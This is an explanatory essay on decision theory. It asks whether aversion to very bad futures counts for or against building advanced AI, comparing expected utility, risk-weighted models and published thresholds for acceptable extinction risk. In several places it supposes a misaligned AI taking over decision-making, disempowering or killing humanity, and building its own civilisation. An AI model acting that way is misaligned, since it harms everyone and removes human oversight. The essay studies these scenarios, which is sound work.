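# Whether aversion to very bad futures counts for or against building advanced AI

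## The choice, the possible futures, and what risk aversion means

Risk aversion is a preference for options whose outcomes are less spread out, even if the average outcome is somewhat worse. For example, a risk-averse person might take 30 units of a good for sure over a coin flip between 100 and nothing. This matters for advanced AI (AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, up to and including superintelligence) because its possible outcomes are extremely spread out. It might end most disease, and it might kill everyone. The risk of extinction gives a cautious person a reason to oppose building it, but it is not obvious that caution counts against building it overall, because extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. A future of vast suffering or permanent tyranny could be worse, and AI might either bring about such a future or help to prevent one.

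### The options and the futures

The broad options are to build advanced AI soon, build it later, or never build it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, then adds the option of waiting while safety research continues. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event to keep the models simple, but grants that the real process may be gradual. Building later can also mean building only once certain conditions are met. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence (text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

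All of these options carry risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation may kill him today, but the disease may kill him if he waits.

Four kinds of future are enough to state the problem:

- a flourishing future, in which very many people live very good lives for a very long time;
- a world much like today's, with its present mixture of good and bad;
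- human extinction;
- a worse-than-extinction future, meaning a lasting future whose total value is below that of no future at all.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses almost the same four futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live with extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. In the worst, the same number live in unremitting pain for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The two in between are extinction within the century and a broad category of middling futures.

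Under each option, each of these futures has some probability. Two people can agree on those probabilities, and on how good or bad each future would be, and still disagree about what to do because they use different rules for weighing them.

### Expected utility

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that option. For example, a coin flip that wins 200 units of utility on heads and loses 100 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (−100) = 50, so someone who follows the rule accepts the bet.

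Part of the rule's authority comes from a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). The condition that matters most here is independence, which requires that if a person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of the same third option should not change that preference.

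A person who maximises expected utility is indifferent to the spread of outcomes as such. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with three bets, whose payoffs we can take to be in units of utility. The first is a coin flip between winning 10 and losing 1. The second is a coin flip between winning 1,000,010 and losing 1,000,001. The third is a lottery in which one ticket in a million wins 5,500,000 and every other ticket loses 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5, after rounding, so an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to prefer any of them, although nearly everyone else would have a preference.

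### Two ways to be cautious

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two coffee drinkers to show that people can be cautious for different reasons. Both prefer one cup for sure to a coin flip between none and two. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but wants a guaranteed minimum and would give it up only for a chance at something very valuable.

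A good has diminishing marginal utility when each further unit adds less value than the one before, as when a second cup of a drink is worth less to someone than the first. Plotted against the number of cups, utility rises and then flattens. Expected utility theory can account for caution that arises this way. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Refusing makes sense if extra decades are worth less to someone who already has many. The economist Charles Jones models the risk from AI with this kind of utility curve, and his results vary widely depending on how sharply the curve bends.

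The curvature of a utility function does not easily explain all risk aversion, though. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down a coin flip between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110, whatever her wealth, must also turn down a coin flip between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum at all. So if curvature explains why she refuses the small bet, which seems like ordinary prudence, it also commits her to refusing the large one however much she could win, which seems absurd.

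The drinker who likes every cup equally has no curve to appeal to. Her caution concerns the gamble: she gives what happens in the worse cases more weight than their probability alone would earn. That is the kind of risk aversion at issue in most of the philosophical argument about AI and extinction. (People can be averse to other things too, such as not knowing the odds, or finding that their own efforts made no difference. Those are separate attitudes from caution about how the world turns out.)

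### Risk-weighted expected utility

The best-developed rule for this second kind of caution is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. It is the work of the philosopher Lara Buchak, who applied it to climate policy in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). To compute it, rank an option's outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the chooser is certain to get at least that much. Then add each improvement over the outcome below it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

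REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

Each additional outcome adds a term of the same form. The risk function r has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never decreases. If r(x) = x, the formula gives expected utility again. The usual risk-averse choice is r(x) = x^k with k above 1, which is less than x except at 0 and 1. The guaranteed minimum then counts in full, and each uncertain improvement over it is weighted by less than its probability.

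Pettigrew's worked example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. Her utility is therefore linear, at one unit per species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. The uncertain reserve has an expected utility of 50, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose it over the certain 49. Under REU, its value is the worst outcome plus the possible improvement weighted by r(0.5), which is 0 + r(0.5) × 100. With k = 1.5, r(0.5) is about 0.354, so the gamble is worth roughly 35 species. Sheila takes the safe trip whenever r(0.5) is below 0.49, which is true for any k above about 1.03.

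The same formula applies to losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues calculate that, with k = 2, a coin flip between 200 and −100 is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. An agent with k = 2 would therefore refuse the bet, even though its expected utility is 50.

An equivalent way to read the formula is as a set of decision weights, one for each outcome, which add up to 1. An outcome's weight is r of the probability of doing at least that well, minus r of the probability of doing strictly better. The weights for a few values of k show what sort of caution a power function produces:

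| k | Sheila's gamble is worth | Weight of the bottom half relative to the top half | Weight of the worst 1% | Weight of the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 50 species | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 35 | 1.8 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 18 | 4.7 | 2.5% | 0.001% |
| 2.58 | 17 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.0007% |

The two right-hand columns show that the weights of unlikely disasters change much less than those of unlikely triumphs. An unlikely disaster gets at most k times the weight its probability would give it, which is a modest increase. An unlikely triumph loses nearly all of its weight. At k = 2, for example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of the best outcome counts as one in ten thousand. With a power function, then, risk aversion means giving little weight to unlikely good outcomes at least as much as it means the heightened fear of catastrophe that people tend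 to imagine. This matters a great deal if the best futures are improbable.

### Why this is more than curved utility

It is tempting to suspect that REU is a roundabout way of bending the utility curve. The standard evidence that it is something else comes from four gambles that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, lays them out as a lottery with 100 tickets. The prizes are in millions of dollars:

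| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People offered A or B tend to take B, the sure million, but when offered C or D they tend to take C. No utility curve yields both choices. On tickets 1 to 89, A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore ignore those tickets when comparing each pair. On tickets 90 to 100, A pays exactly what C pays and B pays exactly what D pays, so if she prefers B to A she must prefer D to C. In symbols, choosing B requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0), and choosing C requires the opposite.

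REU allows both preferences. Suppose five million dollars is worth twice as much to someone as one million, so that the utilities are 0, 1 and 2, and let r(x) = x². Then B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so B wins. C is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and D is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, so C wins. Ticket 100 has a 1% probability in both choices, but its weight depends on its rank. In gamble A it is the only ticket that spoils a sure gain, so it ranks at the bottom and carries a weight of about 2%. In the choice between C and D it only moves the chance of a prize from 10% to 11%, and its weight is about 0.2%.

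Curvature still matters. If five million were worth five times as much as one million, A would score 0.9801 + 0.04 = 1.0201 and beat B. With this risk function, the common choices therefore require both kinds of caution.

Some defenders of expected utility reply by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing after passing up a certain million becomes "nothing, plus regret", which is worse than plain nothing, and splitting the outcomes this way removes the conflict with expected utility. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory that lets people split outcomes freely may rule nothing out. Other defenders hold that reason requires independence and that the Allais choices are mistakes. They add that people who violate independence risk making plans they will later abandon, and can end up turning down free information. These objections are serious, and philosophers have not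 settled them. The Allais case does establish that rank-weighting and curvature are different attitudes, so a conclusion about AI that holds for one need not hold for the other.

Risk aversion of some kind is common. In laboratory experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. However, these experiments involved choices about money, and the percentages alone do not distinguish people with curved utility from people who weight outcomes by rank.

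### How cautious is reasonable

If people may choose their own risk function, a sufficiently extreme one could justify almost any refusal. Buchak therefore distinguishes rational attitudes, which need only be consistent, from reasonable ones, which must also meet some substantive standard. Her example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. The chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law. Expected utility slightly favours music, 1 against 0.99. With r(x) = x², law scores much higher, 0.98 against 0.1, and Buchak regards either career as a reasonable choice. But it would be too cautious to choose law school with a 98% chance of succeeding as a musician, and too reckless to choose music school with a chance of one in a thousand.

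Buchak suggests, in what she calls a very speculative estimate, that caring five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half is not unreasonable but is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. It is also far more cautious than most people are. Mogensen turns this into a condition on the risk function r. The top half gets the weight r(0.5) and the bottom half gets 1 − r(0.5), so a ratio of five to one means r(0.5) = 1/6. For a power function r(p) = pᵏ, that gives k = log₂ 6, or about 2.6. Buchak's illustration uses k = 2.5, which puts about 12% of the weight on the worst 5% of outcomes.

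The figure of 2.6 depends on r being a power function, which could matter for AI. Fixing r at the halfway point doesn't determine its behaviour near the ends. A function that rises in a straight line to 0.33 at x = 0.99 and then climbs steeply to 1 also has r(0.5) = 1/6, so it passes the five-to-one test, yet it puts 67% of the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes. Someone with that function would give up enormous benefits to avoid a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe. Buchak would presumably call this unreasonable, since she thinks there is a limit for every portion of the outcomes, not only the bottom half, but she gives no figure for smaller portions. Results based on power functions therefore describe one family of cautious people, whose aversion to small chances of disaster is fairly mild.

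Maximin, the most extreme form of risk aversion, judges each option only by its worst possible outcome, however improbable. Buchak considers it unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

### Where zero lies, and what suffering-focused values change

Discussions of extinction often give it a utility of zero, with good futures above and terrible ones below. Under REU, the choice of zero doesn't affect which option is better, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of options unchanged. It therefore makes no difference whether we describe survival as a gain over extinction or extinction as a loss. For example, if we subtract 100 from all of Sheila's utilities, her safe trip is worth −51 and the gamble, at k = 1.5, is worth −100 + 35 = −65. The gamble is still worse by the same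 14 units.

The choice of zero point makes no difference in REU, but it matters a great deal in prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built to describe how people actually choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration, which concerned a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% of subjects preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

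Under REU, the order of the futures matters, and so does the spacing between them, meaning how far the worst future lies below extinction compared with how far the best one lies above it. The order determines which outcomes get extra weight. Take some invented probabilities, 1% for a worse-than-extinction future, 10% for extinction, 69% for a world like today's and 20% for flourishing. With k = 2, the weights are 2%, 18.8%, 75.2% and 4%. Extinction still gets nearly twice the weight its probability would give it, even though it is no longer the worst outcome. So when a worse future is added to the list, a cautious person keeps her extra concern about extinction and gains a further concern, weighted at about the same multiple of its probability, about an outcome that may be much worse. If an option makes extinction less likely and the worse future more likely, or the reverse, the choice depends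 on the spacing.

The moral view that suffering counts for more than happiness also affects the spacing between utilities, and it is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Pettigrew separates the two by giving happiness and suffering equal weight. He assigns the long happy future a utility of 10¹⁹, the long miserable one −10¹⁹, and non-existence zero, so all the caution in his model comes from the risk function. A person with suffering-focused values would change the utilities themselves. If she counted a unit of misery as ten times as bad as a unit of happiness is good, the miserable future would have a utility of −10²⁰, regardless of its probability.

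A choice with no uncertainty distinguishes the two attitudes. Suppose the options are an empty world and one that is certain to contain three units of happiness and one of misery. A risk-averse person with symmetric values picks the inhabited world however high her k, because the risk function has no effect on a certain outcome. Someone who counts misery tenfold scores the inhabited world at 3 − 10 = −7 and prefers the empty one, even if she is neutral about risk.

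## If extinction is the worst outcome: how much risk a cautious person would accept

The simplest argument from risk aversion against building advanced AI has four premises:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction.
2. Extinction is the worst thing that could happen.
3. The worst outcome deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it.
4. Not building advanced AI is safe.

Few people deny the first premise outright, but they disagree enormously about the probability. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) collects individual estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban). The third premise is the attitude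 that REU describes. The second and fourth are more doubtful, but even if all four are true, it doesn't follow that a cautious person should oppose building AI, because the premises leave out how much there is to gain.

### The threshold

Give extinction a utility of 0. Let s be the utility of a future without advanced AI, which we are assuming is certain if nobody builds it, and let G be the utility of a future in which AI succeeds. If building leads to extinction with probability p and to success otherwise, its risk-weighted value is (1 − p)^k × G. Building is therefore better than not building when (1 − p)^k × G > s, which rearranges to:

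p < 1 − (s/G)^(1/k)

The right-hand side is the highest extinction risk that the person would accept. The table gives it for several values of s/G, at k = 1 (expected utility) and k = 2.6 (roughly the most caution that Buchak considers reasonable).

| Value of a future without AI, as a share of success (s/G) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 37% | 30% |
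| 0.1 | 90% | 68% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 83% |

Caution always lowers the tolerated risk, but how much depends on the size of the gain. When success would be only slightly better than carrying on without AI, the tolerated risk is roughly the expected-utility figure divided by k. When success would be ten times better, even the most cautious reasonable person would accept a 59% chance of extinction. However high k is, a large enough G justifies any risk short of certain extinction. So even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, a very risk-averse person can still favour building.

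These figures assume that the risk function is a power function. If we instead use the function from the previous section that puts 67% of the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes, the tolerated risk at s/G = 0.4 falls from 30% (the figure for k = 2.6) to about 0.9%, though at s/G = 0.1 it rises from 59% to 70%. So someone who is especially averse to small chances of disaster could reject AI at risks that look easily acceptable in the table.

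The threshold also rises if a world without AI has its own probability q of extinction. The condition then becomes p < 1 − (1 − q) × (s/G)^(1/k). If s/G is 0.4 and k is 2, raising q from 0 to 10% raises the tolerated risk from 37% to 43%. This change is fairly small, so most of the disagreement should be about s/G.

### Why great wealth may not be worth much risk

Curved utility directly affects s/G. If people in rich countries already get most of the benefit that money can give them, then even enormous wealth would not make G much larger than s.

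Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, builds two models around this idea. In the first, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, but each year of running it also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. One more year is worthwhile as long as

v(c) < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American today, since US policy implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. When v reaches g/δ, they should stop.

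How quickly that happens depends on a parameter γ (gamma), which measures how sharply the utility of consumption bends. With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Higher values bend the curve more. If the annual risk is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and the model gives these results:

| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
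|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The 33% figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should not run the AI at all, whichever of these curves it has. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

Two people with the same curve and the same beliefs about AI can also accept different amounts of risk because one of them is poorer. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would accept the 2% annual risk for about five years, until their consumption had risen by roughly 70%.

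Jones's second model is closer to the threshold formula. Society takes a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% a year to 10%. Jones also considers an extreme version in which success brings infinite consumption at once. The highest acceptable risk is:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption, and death rates halve |
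|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Someone might turn down infinite wealth over a 10% risk of extinction because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American average today. That comes to 6 today, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If living standards would otherwise stand still, s/G would be 6/7, and the threshold formula with k = 1 would give a tolerated risk of 14%. But if we discount the future as Jones does, ordinary growth would deliver about half of the remaining gain anyway, which lowers the tolerated risk to 7%. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) illustrates the intuition with the remark that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV.

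Curvature raises s/G in the formula, while rank-weighting raises k, and a person can have both kinds of caution. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, s/G is 13/14, so an expected-utility maximiser would accept a risk of 7.1%, and someone with k = 2 would accept 3.6%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The two right-hand columns of the last table are much higher because the ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer life. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, however rich the person already is. Jones supposes that successful AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, the future is worth about 67 years of present utility with the lower death rate and 50 years with the current one. This puts s/G at about 0.75, so society would accept a risk of about 25% even without any gain in consumption.

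The model behind this result assumes that only the total risk of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this assumption, and says that treating extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner add that evolution might lead us to expect humanity to be more averse to risks that could kill everyone at once, because a population can replace individuals who die separately but can't recover from extinction.

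In Jones's second model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, even if AI makes consumption infinite, because the gamble risks an endless future for a limited gain. If AI halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. This figure is partly an artefact of holding the birth rate constant, which means that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler example without this effect, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The acceptable risk is then at most 50%, even with no discounting.

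### Why a similar model gives a much lower figure

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion with the same family of utility functions. They ask when a benevolent planner should develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that very fast growth requires such AI to take over the main decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise slow everything down. Growth continues at 1.75% a year without a takeover and could reach 30% with one, but the AI might turn out to have the wrong goals.

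In the baseline, with a utility curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With logarithmic utility the figure is about 45%, and with a curvature of 2 it is about 0.001%. If the AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner in the baseline would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

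The 0.28% figure is much lower than anything in Jones's results, mostly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life today compared with death. They set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum, so people's utility is already extremely close to its ceiling. In their baseline, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones uses a figure of 6, which he takes from the values that US agencies use. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discount rate and curvature, but set the value of a year of life at 6 times a year's consumption, the tolerated risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

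This large correction weakens their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid this kind of AI unless it was almost completely safe. It doesn't show that building is justified, though, because many of the expert estimates they collect are above 16%. But their model also leaves out the possibility of longer lives, which would favor building.

### Spending on safety

The two models so far address whether to accept a given level of risk, but society can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the standard American value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

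Whether spending that much makes sense depends on how much it would reduce the risk. In the model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low figures for the first two, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

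The baseline is more optimistic about safety work. It assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the recommended amount was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures includes future generations. Counting one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

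A curvature of 2, which made Jones's society reluctant to gamble for wealth, also makes it willing to give up much of its wealth for safety. This caution can therefore support building AI slowly and at great expense at least as well as it supports never building it.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom arrives at a much higher tolerance because he concentrates on length of life, where the potential gains are largest. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have a roughly 0.07% chance of dying each year, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years if it never rose. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases life expectancy, compared with never launching it, as long as

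(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%.

The threshold is high almost entirely because people are assumed to have 1,400 years left with AI. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. Rank-weighting has a smaller effect. If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed spans, the threshold is 83% at k = 2 and 75% at k = 2.6. Discounting the future matters more than rank-weighting. Bostrom's later models use a discount rate of 3% a year, which lowers the now-or-never threshold to 44%, or to 72% if life after AI would also be twice as good.

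Those later models also let people wait while safety research reduces the risk, and in them Bostrom adds diminishing marginal utility in years of life. He takes the curvature from health economics, where studies typically model the value of a lifespan as its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. His middle value is 0.74, which gives a curvature of 0.26 (1 − 0.74).

To see what this does to the launch date, take a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, with the 3% discount rate and a life after AI that is twice as good. Bostrom's equations then give:

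| Curvature | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 years from now | 25% |
| 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 17% |
| 1 | 13 years | 13% |

His own choice of curvature adds less than two years to the wait. This fits his general finding that curvature makes people wait longer and accept somewhat less risk, but doesn't change the results much.

### Is the curvature too low?

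A curvature of 0.26 looks low. Someone with that preference would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life. Most people would refuse the coin flip in Bostrom's example, which is consistent with a limit of 40% but also with a limit of 10%. Applying the same curvature to 1,400 years also means extrapolating far beyond ordinary human lifespans.

Jones's curvature values of 2 and 3 apply to consumption within a year, and his model counts every year of life equally. Bostrom's 0.26 applies to the total amount of life, so the values are not directly comparable. In Bostrom's formula, a curvature of 1 or more would give immediate death a utility of minus infinity, so a person who had to choose between now and never would accept no risk.

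Bostrom defends his choice mainly by pointing to the empirical studies. He also tries curvatures of 0.15 and 0.35 and a differently shaped utility function, and gets broadly similar launch dates, although the other function can be much more cautious when the gains are very large. The table above suggests he is right about timing. Even a curvature of 1, nearly four times his figure, moves the best launch date by only about six years in that example, because the risk keeps falling while people wait. But the example assumes that safety research makes steady progress. If it stalled, waiting would achieve little, and the choice would again be close to one between launching now and never launching, where curvature matters much more.

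### Is it right to count only existing people?

Bostrom's other controversial choice is to consider only the interests of people who are alive now. If everyone died tomorrow, his model would count the loss of about 40 years of life per person, but not the end of humanity or the loss of the people who would have lived later.

Critics object that this nearly settles the answer in advance. If all that matters is how long present people live, and only AI can make them live much longer, then it follows almost automatically that enormous risks are acceptable. They add that existing people care about more than their own welfare. Many want their children to have children and the world to go on after them.

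Bostrom has replied that he sees this perspective as only one part of a plausible moral view, worth examining separately, and that he has written several other papers that give future generations full weight. He also argues that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future, so the perspective is closer to real politics than its critics acknowledge. In his paper, he notes that old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and suggests that these preferences roughly cancel out.

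These replies are a good defence of doing the calculation, but they don't show that the 97% should guide a decision about everyone's future. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A wish for humanity to continue is also different from concern for grandchildren, and no matching concern for the old and the sick could cancel it out. If we count future people, s includes everyone who would live in a world without AI, and s/G could be much closer to 1. But s/G could also be smaller, if AI would protect humanity from other dangers or allow many more people to live good lives. The answer depends on what the long-term future would be like with and without AI, which Bostrom's model doesn't address.

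### None of these models contains anything worse than death

All of these models assign death or extinction a utility of zero, the lowest possible value. In Jones's work, consumption starts at its present level and only grows, so a surviving person is always better off than a dead one. Growiec and Prettner explicitly require that life never be worse than death. They mention permanent disempowerment and even suffering under the rule of an AI, but they group disempowerment with extinction as "doom", which has a utility of zero in their calculations.

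The assumption matters most in Bostrom's paper. He points out that misaligned superintelligence (superintelligence with the wrong goals) might not kill everyone, and concludes that the acceptable probability of misalignment could be even higher than 97%, plausibly as high as 100%. This makes sense if surviving under a misaligned AI is better than dying, but if some survivors would have lives worse than death, their survival could be a reason against launching. Their misery could also last a long time, since medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could presumably keep them alive in misery for that long too.

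If the models included such outcomes, curved utility would give them great weight. With γ = 2, the utility of a year in Jones's model can never rise above 7, but it can fall without limit. It reaches zero at one-seventh of the average American's consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and at a hundredth of the average it is −93. We shouldn't take this literally as a judgement about poverty, since many people live on less than $5,700 a year and value their lives. But the same curve that makes great wealth add very little utility would also make lasting deprivation far worse than extinction.

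Whether caution counts for or against building AI therefore depends partly on the models' assumptions. In these models, extinction is the only disaster and building AI is its main or only cause, so greater caution almost always lowers the tolerated risk. Adding a single outcome worse than extinction changes this. With s/G = 0.4 and k = 2, the tolerated risk of extinction was 37%. A 1% chance of a future ten times as bad as success is good lowers that figure to 22% if the chance comes with building AI, and raises it to 56% if it comes with not building AI.

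## Futures worse than extinction, and how AI could cause or prevent them

The 1% and the factor of ten in that example are invented. To estimate them, we need to know what such a future would contain, how it could come about and how likely it is. The two main candidates in the literature are s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth, and totalitarian lock-in, which is a tyranny so stable that it lasts indefinitely. The two can overlap, and neither is automatically worse than extinction.

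### When a future is worse than no future

Many people think that some fates are worse than death. In one survey of severely ill hospital patients, most respondents put incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed in that category. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite this survey and argue that a whole civilisation could have a fate worse than death too. They score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0, and distinguish three outcomes:

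- astronomical suffering, in which a fraction of a vast population suffers terribly, and that fraction is large enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history;
- net suffering, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time;
- pan-generational net suffering, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

On this scoring, only the third, which includes Pettigrew's long miserable future, is certain to be worse than extinction. The first may be far better than extinction. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁹ suffering minds, more than a billion times the number of people alive today, but the other 99.9999% could still be happy. So even a good estimate of s-risk would not be an estimate of the probability of a future worse than extinction.

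The answer also depends on how bad misery is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose a fraction f of lives are miserable, the rest are happy, and a miserable life is w times as bad as a happy life is good. The value of the future is then proportional to (1 − f) − w × f, which is negative when f is greater than 1/(1 + w).

| View | Share of miserable lives that makes a future worse than extinction |
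|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally (w = 1) | more than 50% |
| Suffering counts 4 times as much | more than 20% |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | more than 9% |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | more than 1% |
| No amount of happiness can make up for torture | any, if the misery is that severe |
| Creating happy people adds no value, but creating miserable people subtracts it | any, among people who don't exist yet |

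The first row represents classical utilitarianism. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right. He thinks bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, which falls between the second and third rows.

On the view in the last row, it is no loss if a happy person never comes into existence. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the empty future afterwards would be neither good nor bad. Adding astronomical numbers of miserable new people would be much worse than extinction, and adding astronomical numbers of happy ones would not compensate. Philosophers have found this view very hard to state without unacceptable implications, but the intuition behind it is common.

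Even if AI kills everyone, the future may not be empty. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. That civilisation might contain great happiness, great suffering or no experience at all. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction from AI therefore doesn't show whether the result would be better or worse than an empty universe, although the models in the previous section all score extinction as zero.

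### Digital minds that suffer

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of pursuing some large-scale goal, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that arises naturally. The main example of the first kind is the suffering of digital minds.

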